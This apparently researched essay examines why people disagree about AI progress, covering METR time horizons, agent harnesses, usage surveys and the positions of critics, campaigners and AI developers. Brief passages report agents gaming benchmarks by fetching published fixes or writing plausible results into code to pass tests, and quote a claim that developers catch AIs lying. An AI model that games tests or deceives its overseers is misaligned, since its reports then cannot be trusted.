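chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the agent's time horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half.

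The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR (2026) wrote in January that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, which works out to doubling roughly every three and a half months. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months, which would mean an eightfold increase in a year. METR's original long-run trend was slower, with horizons doubling every six to seven months, or growing about three- to fourfold a year.

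In May, METR warned that its set of tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest evidence on public models and described their abilities as increasingly hard to measure. According to Newsroom America, the update added tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended.

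Most of the growth probably comes from better models. In its February comparison, METR found no clear advantage for more sophisticated scaffolding, and it was still using two general-purpose scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, for most of its measurements.

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. In January, METR estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results under different assumptions about human working times. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In March, METR (2026) wrote that other reasonable choices of curve would cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

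A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for it. This mainly affects comparisons with early models, since the best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025.

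### What a 50% success rate means in practice

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the task would take a person, not how long an agent works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would.

A 16-hour horizon also doesn't mean that people can safely hand over every task shorter than 16 hours. If success falls with task length at an illustrative rate of *k* = 0.6, an agent with that horizon would succeed on 84% of one-hour tasks and 80% of tasks lasting just over an hour and a half.

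Whether a 50% success rate is useful depends on how long the result takes to check. Suppose a task takes a person eight hours by hand and an agent succeeds at it half the time. If the person can check the agent's work in half an hour and redoes the task when it fails, the average time is 0.5 + 4 = 4.5 hours. If checking takes five hours, the average is 9 hours, one hour longer than doing the task by hand. METR notes that some tasks need a success rate above 98% before they are worth automating, and that its benchmark has too few tasks to measure reliability at 99%.

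The tasks in METR's main time-horizon tests are also unusually tidy. They are self-contained, come with clear instructions and don't require knowledge of a particular company. METR therefore compares its human times with those of a new hire or freelancer, rather than someone who already knows the project. Horizons vary between kinds of work, and in January METR estimated that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen.

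Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the benchmark badly overstates what agents can do in real research. He compares company data on actual work with the task lengths that models should be able to handle, which he extrapolates from their general benchmark scores. His ratios imply that agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. For the same models, he had extrapolated lengths 33 and 41 times as long.

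The gap is probably real, but its exact size is doubtful. The longer figures are extrapolations from other scores, not METR measurements of those models. Some real requests may also be impossible, an objection that Naam addresses. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Still, Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read a benchmark horizon as the length of an assignment an ordinary manager can delegate.

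### Does the credit belong to the model or the system?

A sceptic could accept these results and still say that the loop merely hides a weak model, because retrying until a test passes is closer to trial and error than to understanding. Agents do sometimes succeed in ways that have little to do with solving the problem. When Liu and Han first ran their experiment with internet access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of trials, so the researchers discarded those runs and cut off access. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that looked up a benchmark's answers online or wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass its tests.

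Trial and error can't explain the differences between models. In Liu and Han's experiment, the weak model had the same tools and the same chance to correct itself as the strong one, but solved less than half as many of the hardest tasks. A loop gives a model the chance to recover from an error, but the model still has to interpret the error message and choose what to try next.

The opposing view is that people should judge the whole system, because the whole system is what acts in the world. Lewis and *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* both make a version of this argument about benchmarks. It is also the more sensible way to judge consequences. An employer who wants bugs fixed has little reason to care whether the model or a test caught the mistake, and a customer whose data an agent deletes has little reason to care which part of the system was at fault.

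The sceptic's argument is stronger as a warning about work that has no good tests. A technologist who has watched agents repair code all week has good evidence about repairing code but weaker evidence about law. The evidence is equally weak when a critic sees a chatbot get a simple question wrong in one reply and judges from that what the same model could do with tools and tests.

Developers also train models to work inside loops, which makes it harder to separate the model's contribution from the scaffolding's. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success. Any task with an automatic check can serve as practice, so developers can also use the tests that help an agent correct its work to train the next model to make fewer mistakes. Models can learn habits that scaffolding once had to supply, such as making a plan or running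 the tests before finishing.

This training can make a model dependent on the software it practised with. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when researchers moved them to another. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could gain an advantage by training Claude inside Claude Code and adjusting each to suit the other. So far, any such advantage in coding looks small. On Liu and Han's larger set of mostly easier tasks, Opus 5.5 did about 2 points better in Claude Code than in the other two harnesses. On the 45 hardest tasks, it did as well in mini-SWE-agent, which gives it only a command line, as it did in Claude Code.

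## Do people inside and outside the industry see the same systems?

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, argued in April 2026 that people disagree about AI partly because they have used different products. He said many had tried a free version of ChatGPT the year before, laughed at its mistakes and let that shape their opinion. Others paid for the newest models, ran them as agents and used them professionally for programming, mathematics and research. Karpathy called the year's progress in those fields staggering. He thought the two groups were talking past each other.

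His example compared two OpenAI products. In viral videos, ChatGPT's voice mode got simple questions wrong, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash, where you need the car. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, could work for an hour and coherently reorganise all the code in a large program. Willison (2026) pointed out that voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model, which few users would guess because the AI you can talk to feels as if it should be the smartest. When asked, it gave April 2024 as the date its knowledge ended. Models can be wrong about that date, but if this one was right, the videos showed technology about two years old.

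Karpathy didn't think a subscription would close the gap. Even people who pay $200 a month may notice little change if they mostly use AI for search, writing and advice. He said AI had improved faster at coding because code can pass or fail a test, which gives reinforcement learning a clear signal of success, and because business customers pay well for coding, so AI companies assign more staff to it.

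Willison describes a case from March that shows how useful a clear signal can be. Tobias Lütke, the head of the online shopping company Shopify, set a coding agent to work on Liquid, a 20-year-old program that Shopify uses to build web pages. The agent made around 120 experimental changes. A script measured the speed each time, and 974 tests checked that nothing had broken. Liquid ended up 53% faster at its main job. Somebody who asks a chatbot to improve a wedding speech can't run a script to check whether the new version is better.

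Karpathy had recently changed his own mind. In October 2025 he said that coding agents had been "net unhelpful" on one of his projects because they kept misreading his unusual code. The following February he wrote that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He had excellent access to the technology both times. A programmer who gave up on agents in October and never tried them again could easily still hold Karpathy's old opinion in good faith.

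### The model, the software and the instructions

In *Why no one can agree about AI progress right now*, Brian Heseung Kim (2026) divides what users see into three parts: the "mind" (the model), the "body" (the software and tools around it) and the "instructions" (what the user asks for and how). He imagines a brilliant robot that has to fold his laundry. It will fail if it has claws for hands, however good his instructions are, or if it has perfect hands but he shouts "Get to work!" from another room.

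If a user asks an excellent language model to summarise a new academic paper without letting it search for the paper, the model will probably make something up, and the user will reasonably conclude that it is unreliable. Having any tools at all probably matters more than which harness (the software that connects the model to its tools) supplies them.

The effect of instructions is harder to predict. Kim notes that very thorough instructions can make results worse, and that an agent may misread a PDF but understand the same text in a simpler format. People discover these things by trial and error and share them on Reddit and GitHub, so someone who follows those discussions can get much more from the same subscription than someone who doesn't. Advertising can hide this work. Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900, but disclosed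 in the same announcement that the prompt was many thousands of lines long.

Kim is closer to the enthusiasts on what AI can do and to the sceptics on how soon it will transform society. Until the tools become easier to use, he writes, the best current abilities "might as well not exist" for most people. He has an interest in saying that people need help using AI tools, since he makes a tool for newcomers to Claude Code. His scheme also makes it too easy to excuse the model by blaming a bad answer on the instructions. A fairer test would give the newest models short, clear questions.

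### One good answer and sixteen in a row

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), all from Google, did roughly this in November in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and grouped them in families of four close variants. They asked 18 models every question six times, without tools. From the answers they estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if asked each of the four variants in a family four times.

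The five most consistent models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% on the stricter measure. Smaller, faster models did far worse. The table shows the top model and four others at their highest tested reasoning settings.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right 16 times out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98% | 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93% | 74% |
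| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 84% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 75% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 69% | 19% |

If errors were spread randomly, a model that was right 97% of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The top five did much better because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra, the extreme case, was right on 97.8% of single tries and would get the same question right four times in a row 97.5% of the time, so it nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed on a given question.

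So two people can use the same model with the same settings and honestly disagree about it, because one asks a question it gets wrong every time and the other never does. Their questions might even be almost the same. Among the 12 best models, most question families with any failure had it in just one of the four variants, and the model answered the other three correctly on all six tries.

Performance also depends on the reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 68% on the strict measure at its highest setting and 35% at a low one, so two Sonnet 5.5 users could be describing quite different performance. This supports Karpathy's point about products. But the newest models still make some of the mistakes people laugh at. About 73% of wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

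The exam doesn't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, which lowers the models' scores. They also kept a family of questions only if at least three of four human testers had solved its original question, which raises the human score. Even so, the testers got 91% of those original questions right, a lower score than the best models got on a single try across the whole exam. The testers answered each question only once, so we don't know how people would do on 16 tries.

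### Who uses what

A February 2026 Pew Research Center survey found that about half of American adults used chatbots. ChatGPT was the most popular, used by 44% of adults, followed by Google's Gemini (24%) and Microsoft's Copilot (17%). Only 6% used Claude. The most common purpose was searching for information (42%), and 38% of employed adults used chatbots for work. Only 18% of all adults were extremely or very confident in using them.

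These figures don't distinguish between free chatbots, paid plans and agents. The brand name doesn't help much, because someone who uses ChatGPT may be asking for recipes or running Codex for hours. Epoch AI's July survey comes closer to measuring the use of agents. In it, about one in five employed Americans said they delegated work to AI, but that could mean anything from asking for a finished email to leaving an agent to work on a large program unsupervised.

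The benefits at work go mostly to a small group. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, asked 20,275 American workers about AI in the summer of 2026. More than half (55%) used it less than once a month or never. Only 9% reported saving at least eight hours a week, and this group accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. The share who saved at least an hour a week varied widely by industry:

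| Industry | Workers who save at least an hour a week |
|---|---|
| Information and technology | 74% |
| Banking and finance | 54% |
| Professional services | 50% |
| Health care and social assistance | 26% |
| Hospitality and service | 20% |

Lazer and colleagues used an opt-in sample and relied on workers' own estimates, so the exact percentages may be off, but these limitations are unlikely to explain such a large difference between industries. A programmer and a hotel receptionist should therefore give different answers about what AI does for people like them.

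Even frequent users outside technical work mostly describe modest changes. In a Gallup survey reported in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), these users said they spent less time searching and writing, but most saw no change in how they collaborated or how much mental effort their work took. Karpathy thought progress was least noticeable in searching and writing.

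Managers' experience with AI is also limited. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. More than two-thirds of executives used it regularly, but for an average of an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. The study first appeared in February, so we can learn little from it about the agents that impressed Karpathy. Mandate's figures for weekly chatbot use in different countries don't show who has access to agents either.

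At Anthropic, by contrast, Wilmers and colleagues describe staff doing "meta-work", which means building tools to keep track of their AI agents and monitoring what the agents produce. For these employees, using AI is more like supervising a department than visiting a website.

### Does different use explain different opinions?

The reported time savings fit Karpathy's argument. Anthropic's staff were more than twice as likely as other Americans who use AI at work to say that it cut the time for a suitable task by at least three-quarters. Lazer and colleagues found an even larger difference when they asked workers about other people doing similar work. Of those who used AI at least monthly, 51% said it was already making these people more productive, compared with 10% of other workers. Part of that difference must come from the respondents' jobs, since AI is more useful in some jobs than in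 others.

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* reports that the public and Anthropic's staff rate AI's present abilities similarly. This is a problem for Karpathy, because if people outside the industry were judging AI by an old voice assistant, they should rate it much lower. They may instead learn about its abilities from the news. A bus driver can know that AI solves hard mathematical problems even if it has never saved her any time. The opt-in sample may also have missed many of the people who know least about AI.

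This result is still consistent with a narrower version of Karpathy's argument. Experience may affect what people expect next more than what they believe about the present. Someone who found agents useless in October and indispensable in February has experienced the speed of the change, and may expect more progress by 2030 than someone who learned the same facts from the news. Sacher and colleagues favour this general kind of explanation.

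### Young adults use AI more and like it less

Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) suggests that familiarity with AI does not necessarily make people positive about it. Young adults are familiar with AI but are not among its biggest supporters. The last three columns give people's views of AI's effect on society over the next 20 years.

| Age | Use chatbots | Use them daily | Negative | Positive | Not sure |
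|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 31% | 48% | 14% | 8% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 34% | 39% | 17% | 12% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 19% | 38% | 18% | 12% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 7% | 35% | 15% | 21% |

Some of the difference arises because older people answered "not sure" more often. Without those answers, about 52% of adults under 30 were negative, compared with about 44% of those aged 65 and over, which narrows the gap from 13 points to 8. Chatbot use can't fully explain the difference, because people aged 30 to 49 use chatbots about as much as people under 30 but are much less negative.

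Pew's totals don't show that using AI makes young people dislike it. The same totals could also arise if 40% of chatbot users under 30 were negative about AI, compared with 64% of non-users, and if the figures for people aged 65 and over were 25% and 38%. Users would then be less negative than non-users in both age groups, yet about 48% of the young and 35% of the old would be negative overall. In that case, something other than chatbot use would have to make the young more negative.

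Work is a plausible explanation. Lazer and colleagues found that 27% of workers aged 18 to 24 expected AI to have only a negative effect on their job over the next five years, compared with about 15% of those aged 25 to 64. The youngest workers were also less likely to save time with it. They may be right to worry, since Wilmers and colleagues report that junior roles make up a shrinking share of Anthropic's technical hiring. A young programmer could be more impressed by agents than anyone else in the survey and more worried as a result.

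Karpathy was explaining why some people take AI's abilities more seriously, and someone can do that and be frightened, so his argument doesn't predict that heavy users will like AI. Most young chatbot users also aren't the people he had in mind, who run agents on large programs. In Pew's survey, 54% of adults under 30 used chatbots to search for information and 20% for emotional support.

### Why lower worry among users proves little

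Daily users in Anthropic's Public Record survey were less worried about job loss than people who never used AI at work, but the same pattern would appear if worried people avoided AI.

A survey could find that daily AI users are less worried about AI than other workers even if using it never changes anyone's mind. In a group of 100 workers, 50 might be worried about AI. If 30% of the worried workers and 60% of the others use AI daily, 15 of the 45 daily users will be worried (33%), compared with 35 of the remaining 55 workers (64%), a gap of about 30 points.

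Seniority could also explain why people who use AI are calmer about it, since it might both make them feel secure and give them work that AI can speed up. Lazer and colleagues found that senior workers were more likely to save time with AI and less afraid of it. Only 9% of those who set their organisation's strategy expected a purely negative effect on their job, compared with 22% of those with limited experience who mostly follow instructions. Some use isn't voluntary. In workplaces where almost everyone used AI, 66% of workers said their employer had come to expect more from them.

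Other evidence links heavy use to more worry. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes most people as finding AI only modestly useful, while many who build it or use it obsessively fear that it could severely damage or destroy humanity. Anthropic found that Claude users worried more about losing work if they worked in occupations whose tasks Claude performs most often. This doesn't contradict the Public Record, which compared daily users with people who never use AI at work, whereas the Claude study compared users with one another. People who delegate half their job to an agent may know something that occasional users and non-users don't.

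To find out whether use changes opinions, researchers would need to give agents to randomly chosen people and later compare their opinions with those of people who didn't get one. Surveying the same people before and after they start using agents would be weaker, because news and events at work could also change their minds, but it would be better than a single poll.

### What specialists may get wrong

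Karpathy's explanation also gives outsiders reason to be cautious about technologists' forecasts, because people who work in code and mathematics see an unrepresentative sample of AI's progress. A programmer who spends a year watching agents write code and then predicts the future of consulting could be making the same kind of mistake as someone who judges Codex by voice mode.

In November 2025 Karpathy argued that to practise a task, a model needs a way to start again, many quick attempts and an automatic score. Coding problems usually meet all three conditions, but a year of teaching a class meets none, since nobody can rerun the year, each attempt takes months, and exam results measure only part of what the pupils learned. A teacher who finds AI less impressive than programmers do may be right about what it can do for teaching.

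The contrast between fields is not absolute. Software can check that every case cited in a legal brief exists, even though it can't tell whether the argument will persuade a judge. Skills learned on checkable tasks might also carry over to other work, though The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* treats how far they do as an open question. So it is reasonable to expect slower progress in law or teaching, but not to conclude that it will stay slow.

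Specialists can also be too confident about software itself. A program can pass every test and still be so badly organised that the next person struggles to change it. Willison wrote in 2025 that most software engineering means developing existing systems, where it is crucial that people can understand the code. Lütke's agent could use 974 tests to check whether Liquid still worked, but those tests didn't measure how hard the new code would be to maintain.

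## What harms do civil society groups and AI developers each warn of?

Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, worries about software that works well enough to use but that nobody has properly reviewed. He criticises the AI industry but accepts that its agents have improved. Others who warn about AI include people who expect institutions to determine how quickly it has effects, people who campaign to limit or stop its development, and people who build it. Job loss is the public's most common worry, but these groups mostly emphasise other harms.

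### Critics who accept that agents work

In *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (2026), Salvaggio wrote that this was no time to deny that AI works, because many users could see for themselves that it did. He thinks critics are wrong to add "and it doesn't even work!" to their other complaints, since a system that doesn't work can't threaten anybody's job, and opponents of an industry that was really failing would only have to wait.

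The harms Salvaggio describes get worse as more people use agents. One is "slopware", software that people generate faster than anyone can review it. A man who lives alone might have an agent write a household budget program whose code contains a fixed value that happens to suit him. If he shares it with a single mother, the same value could cause her to incur overdraft fees. Errors can also build up unseen when one automated step feeds another. Salvaggio imagines a small town whose new program for scheduling rubbish collection sends residents' requests to a spreadsheet that it deletes every night.

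He is most concerned about governments using agents to make decisions about benefits, as vendors and others encourage them to do. A retiree wrongly refused a benefit must work to get the mistake corrected, and may find no official who can explain it.

Better models don't necessarily reduce the number of such mistakes. Suppose an agency automates 10,000 decisions a year and gets 3% wrong, affecting 300 people. If a new model halves the error rate and the agency then automates 100,000 decisions, 1,500 people get a wrong answer. But if caseworkers had been getting 5% of the other 90,000 decisions wrong, the total number of mistakes falls from 4,800 to 1,500. So the number of errors alone isn't a sufficient argument against automation. Salvaggio's point about accountability is stronger, since even a rare error can ruin someone who has no way to appeal.

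Salvaggio also argues that hallucinations, or invented facts, are mathematically impossible to eliminate, and that people will be tempted to trust a model too much if it seems more reliable. The second claim matters more in practice. An error rate above zero can still be low enough for many jobs, and an agent can catch some of its own mistakes by running tests, but people who have seen 50 good results in a row may stop checking.

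His claim about resources is partly right. Calling a model repeatedly in a loop uses more computing than getting a single reply, although Vats and Golev's comparison of harnesses suggests that much of the waste comes from how developers design the software. But he also says that a beginner who changes one line of code sets a whole "flock" of models to work, when many agents are a single model called repeatedly.

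The flock refers to a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who called language models "stochastic parrots". They meant that a model reproduces statistically likely patterns from its training data. They also asked in the title whether language models could be too big, and Salvaggio thinks that question matters just as much now that companies are investing heavily in data.

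The parrot comparison is no longer a good guide to what language models can do. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem wasn't in the training data for a model to repeat. But Bender and colleagues' questions about size and cost don't depend on the comparison, because a model can prove a new theorem and still have cost too much to train or give biased answers about people.

The AI Now Institute, an independent research group, similarly argues that artificial general intelligence is so vague and grand a goal that companies can use it to justify almost any harm or expense. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate by saying that people were not organised to solve climate change anyway. On that reasoning, society should build more data centres and hope that a future AI solves the problem. The institute also thinks talk of an approaching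 breakthrough gives governments an excuse to neglect what present systems do to people.

Some of the institute's evidence is out of date. It cited a survey, published in March 2025, in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. It also called the models shallow, which is hard to defend now. But even if AI becomes very capable, that won't settle who should pay for the electricity and water it uses in the meantime.

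The institute also argues that warnings about human extinction help the industry by making its products look immensely powerful and encouraging an arms race with China. The warnings haven't deterred investors. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. This doesn't show that the warnings attracted the money, since Anthropic also had fast-growing products.

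Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, thinks Anthropic has always worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about ordinary harms such as chatbot errors. *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* reports her criticism and notes that people had already used Claude in fraud schemes and to steal Mexican government data. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) calls it a scandal that debate about AI still follows 1990s science fiction, in which machines suddenly become superintelligent and either destroy people or serve them.

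### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also think that people and institutions, not the technology alone, determine what AI does to a society, but they are much more hopeful than Salvaggio about the result. They set out their position in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that it will transform the economy over decades. They don't mean that it is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

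They argue that AI affects the economy through several stages, each with its own speed limit: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms decide to adopt the products, and use then spreads through the economy. Suppose a medical AI takes one year to develop, two to turn into a tested product, three to reach most hospitals and four more to change how they work. Developing the model ten times faster would shorten the ten-year process by only about 11 months.

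This arithmetic assumes that AI speeds up only the first stage. If it also helped companies build the product and hospitals reorganise, all the stages could get shorter. Much of the dispute between Narayanan and Kapoor and their opponents is about how much AI can shorten the later stages.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to cause harms like those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, such as inequality. They therefore recommend resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand and recover from damage. They oppose drastic measures to control a superintelligence because they think such measures would make these harms worse if AI turns out to be like earlier technologies.

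When Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan founded a research organisation called STABL in November, they restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They still expect human and organisational change to limit the speed of AI's effects. But they expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they call for "dramatic institutional change". Their call is more urgent than the 2025 essay, in which Narayanan and Kapoor said that keeping control of AI required no drastic policy interventions.

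Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the new emphasis with medicine. Some technologists predict that superintelligence will quickly cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics about the trials, but think the next step is to ask whether drug testing could safely become faster. They also criticise people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed. One example they give is resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

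Kapoor and colleagues also want to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They asked agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. This is useful evidence because most tests of AI research use tasks that can be checked automatically. AI could already be speeding up research despite this result, since an agent that can't write a publishable paper may still do most of the programming for a person who can.

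Some critics reject the word "normal" altogether. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, recalled that Narayanan and Kapoor's previous book was called *AI Snake Oil* and considered "normal" a very different kind of claim, at least rhetorically. Narayanan and Kapoor had already tried to prevent one misunderstanding of the word with a heading in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), "Normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable".

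The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, replied that AI is not a normal technology. According to readers who quoted and paraphrased the reply in their comments, the group pointed out how many professionals already used AI and how quickly ChatGPT had gained users. It also rejected the idea that human intelligence is close to a natural limit, arguing that the best mathematician among a few thousand people is much weaker than the best among billions, so the ability of the very best seems limited by the number of people born rather than by how intelligent a mind can be.

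One commenter made a good objection to the evidence about speed. Millions of people can start using a chatbot in a month, but safety depends on how soon agents control important processes. The commenter still had to sign documents in ink and fax them to people who had started using email four decades earlier. Surveys can support both sides, since chatbots have spread quickly but most American workers still rarely or never use AI.

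Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, also disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about control. According to Prospect, he told the New York Times that developers were "catching our AIs lying", even though nobody had instructed or trained them to. If he is right, a slow rollout would give people more time to respond but wouldn't by itself make the systems safe to rely on.

### Campaigners who want limits or a halt

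Many campaigners take developers' forecasts seriously and conclude that the developers should stop. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported doing so, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*.

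These campaigners most fear the loss of human control, which would harm everybody, including people who never used AI. They ask for public support as well as scientific agreement because a company that builds an uncontrollable system takes that risk on other people's behalf without asking them.

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, led *The MisAnthropic Statement* against Anthropic on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. The signatories pointed out that Anthropic was competing to be the first to build self-improving AI, even though it had warned that people might lose control of such a system and that it might give a few of them too much power. They accused the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, staff and the public while weakening its safety pledges.

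One charge was that in February Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. The Center for AI Safety also said that Anthropic presented recursive self-improvement to investors as a major advantage while warning everyone else about it. Both messages can be sincere, because a technology can be profitable and dangerous, but the expected profit gives the company a strong reason to underestimate the danger.

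More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November. They included leaders of the campaign group PauseAI, the chief executive of the Authors Guild, Gary Marcus, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. The signatories clearly don't agree on a remedy, and the statement doesn't call for a halt. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) called them a "rare coalition". They are united by distrust of one company, so the number of signatures is poor evidence of support for a ban.

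Campaigners also warn about military use. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, noted that companies which once broadly prohibited military work were now seeking it, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). In the same article, Mistral, which lets customers download and modify its models, complained that the safety report under discussion penalised open models. It added that it is also risky for a handful of companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone else. Limits on powerful AI could increase that risk if only a few large companies could afford to comply.

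### Developers who warn and keep building

Some AI developers warn of much the same dangers as the campaigners. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about AI that automates AI research. They warned of a real risk that AI's abilities would grow faster than people could understand or control. They said that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately setting the pace of AI development.

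The letter's signatories asked for the ability to slow down but did not call for a slowdown. This helps explain why both the chief executive of Anthropic and Leo Gao of OpenAI signed it. Gao wrote in his comment that the world was "locked in a deadly race". Jacob Coxon, who warned of human extinction two months later, also signed.

The signatories are not a representative sample of AI company staff. The list had 1,134 named or anonymous entries when the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied it in July. Nearly half (533) came from Anthropic, with 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Employees who disagreed also had no reason to sign.

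In September, Dario Amodei went further than the letter. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. He wanted companies to take longer to make their models safe before moving on. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of powerful ones, but that an extra year or two of research now could greatly reduce the risk.

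His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them in detail:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a leading model or started using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the government could block unsafe ones.
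- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
- A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- The law would moderate how fast AI's abilities advance across the industry.

Amodei suggested that the wait might last 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (making a model reliably act as its developers intend). These delays are a real disadvantage for a company in a race, but the voluntary wait is much shorter than the one he would impose on everybody. This fits his view that voluntary measures are not enough, since a single company could defect and put the public at risk.

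He still opposes a general pause. He thinks it would be infeasible, would delay great benefits, and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He believes a careful company at the front of the industry can lead its rivals to adopt better practices, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they rejected, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

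The disagreement between Amodei and the campaigners depends largely on how Anthropic affects its rivals. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a more careful sixth company has a 0.5% chance. The chance that at least one of the first five causes a catastrophe is 9.6%. The table shows the overall risk in different cases.

| Effect of the sixth company on the other five | Risk at each of the five | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
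|---|---|---|
| It doesn't exist | 2% | 9.6% |
| None | 2% | 10.1% |
| They copy its safety practices | 1.5% | 7.7% |
| Competition makes them hurry | 2.5% | 12.3% |

The invented numbers illustrate why being safer than its rivals isn't enough for a new company. It always adds some risk, so it makes the world safer only if it makes the other companies safer. Amodei acknowledges that leading the industry gives Anthropic more influence but also accelerates the field. His story about recruits is evidence of that influence, while the pledge Anthropic dropped in February suggests that competition can weaken a careful company too. Neither example shows which effect is larger.

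Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. He objected to letting the industry police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Rules that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader. A mandatory wait before using a new model is less obviously self-serving, because the company with the strongest one would have the most to lose.

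Arguments about motive apply to every group in this debate. *AI Risks* (2023) described rival factions, some interested in revenue and others in national security, whose coded language made it harder for lawmakers to see what each faction wanted. But a proposal can be good even if the person making it has a bad motive. Karpf, who has no AI company to promote, also supports regulation.

### Where the positions differ and overlap

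| | Critics of the industry | Normal-technology view | Campaigners for limits | Developers who warn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main harm** | Errors nobody answers for, wasted resources, corporate power | Inequality and other harms familiar from earlier technologies | Loss of human control, possibly extinction | Loss of control, cyberattacks, biological weapons |
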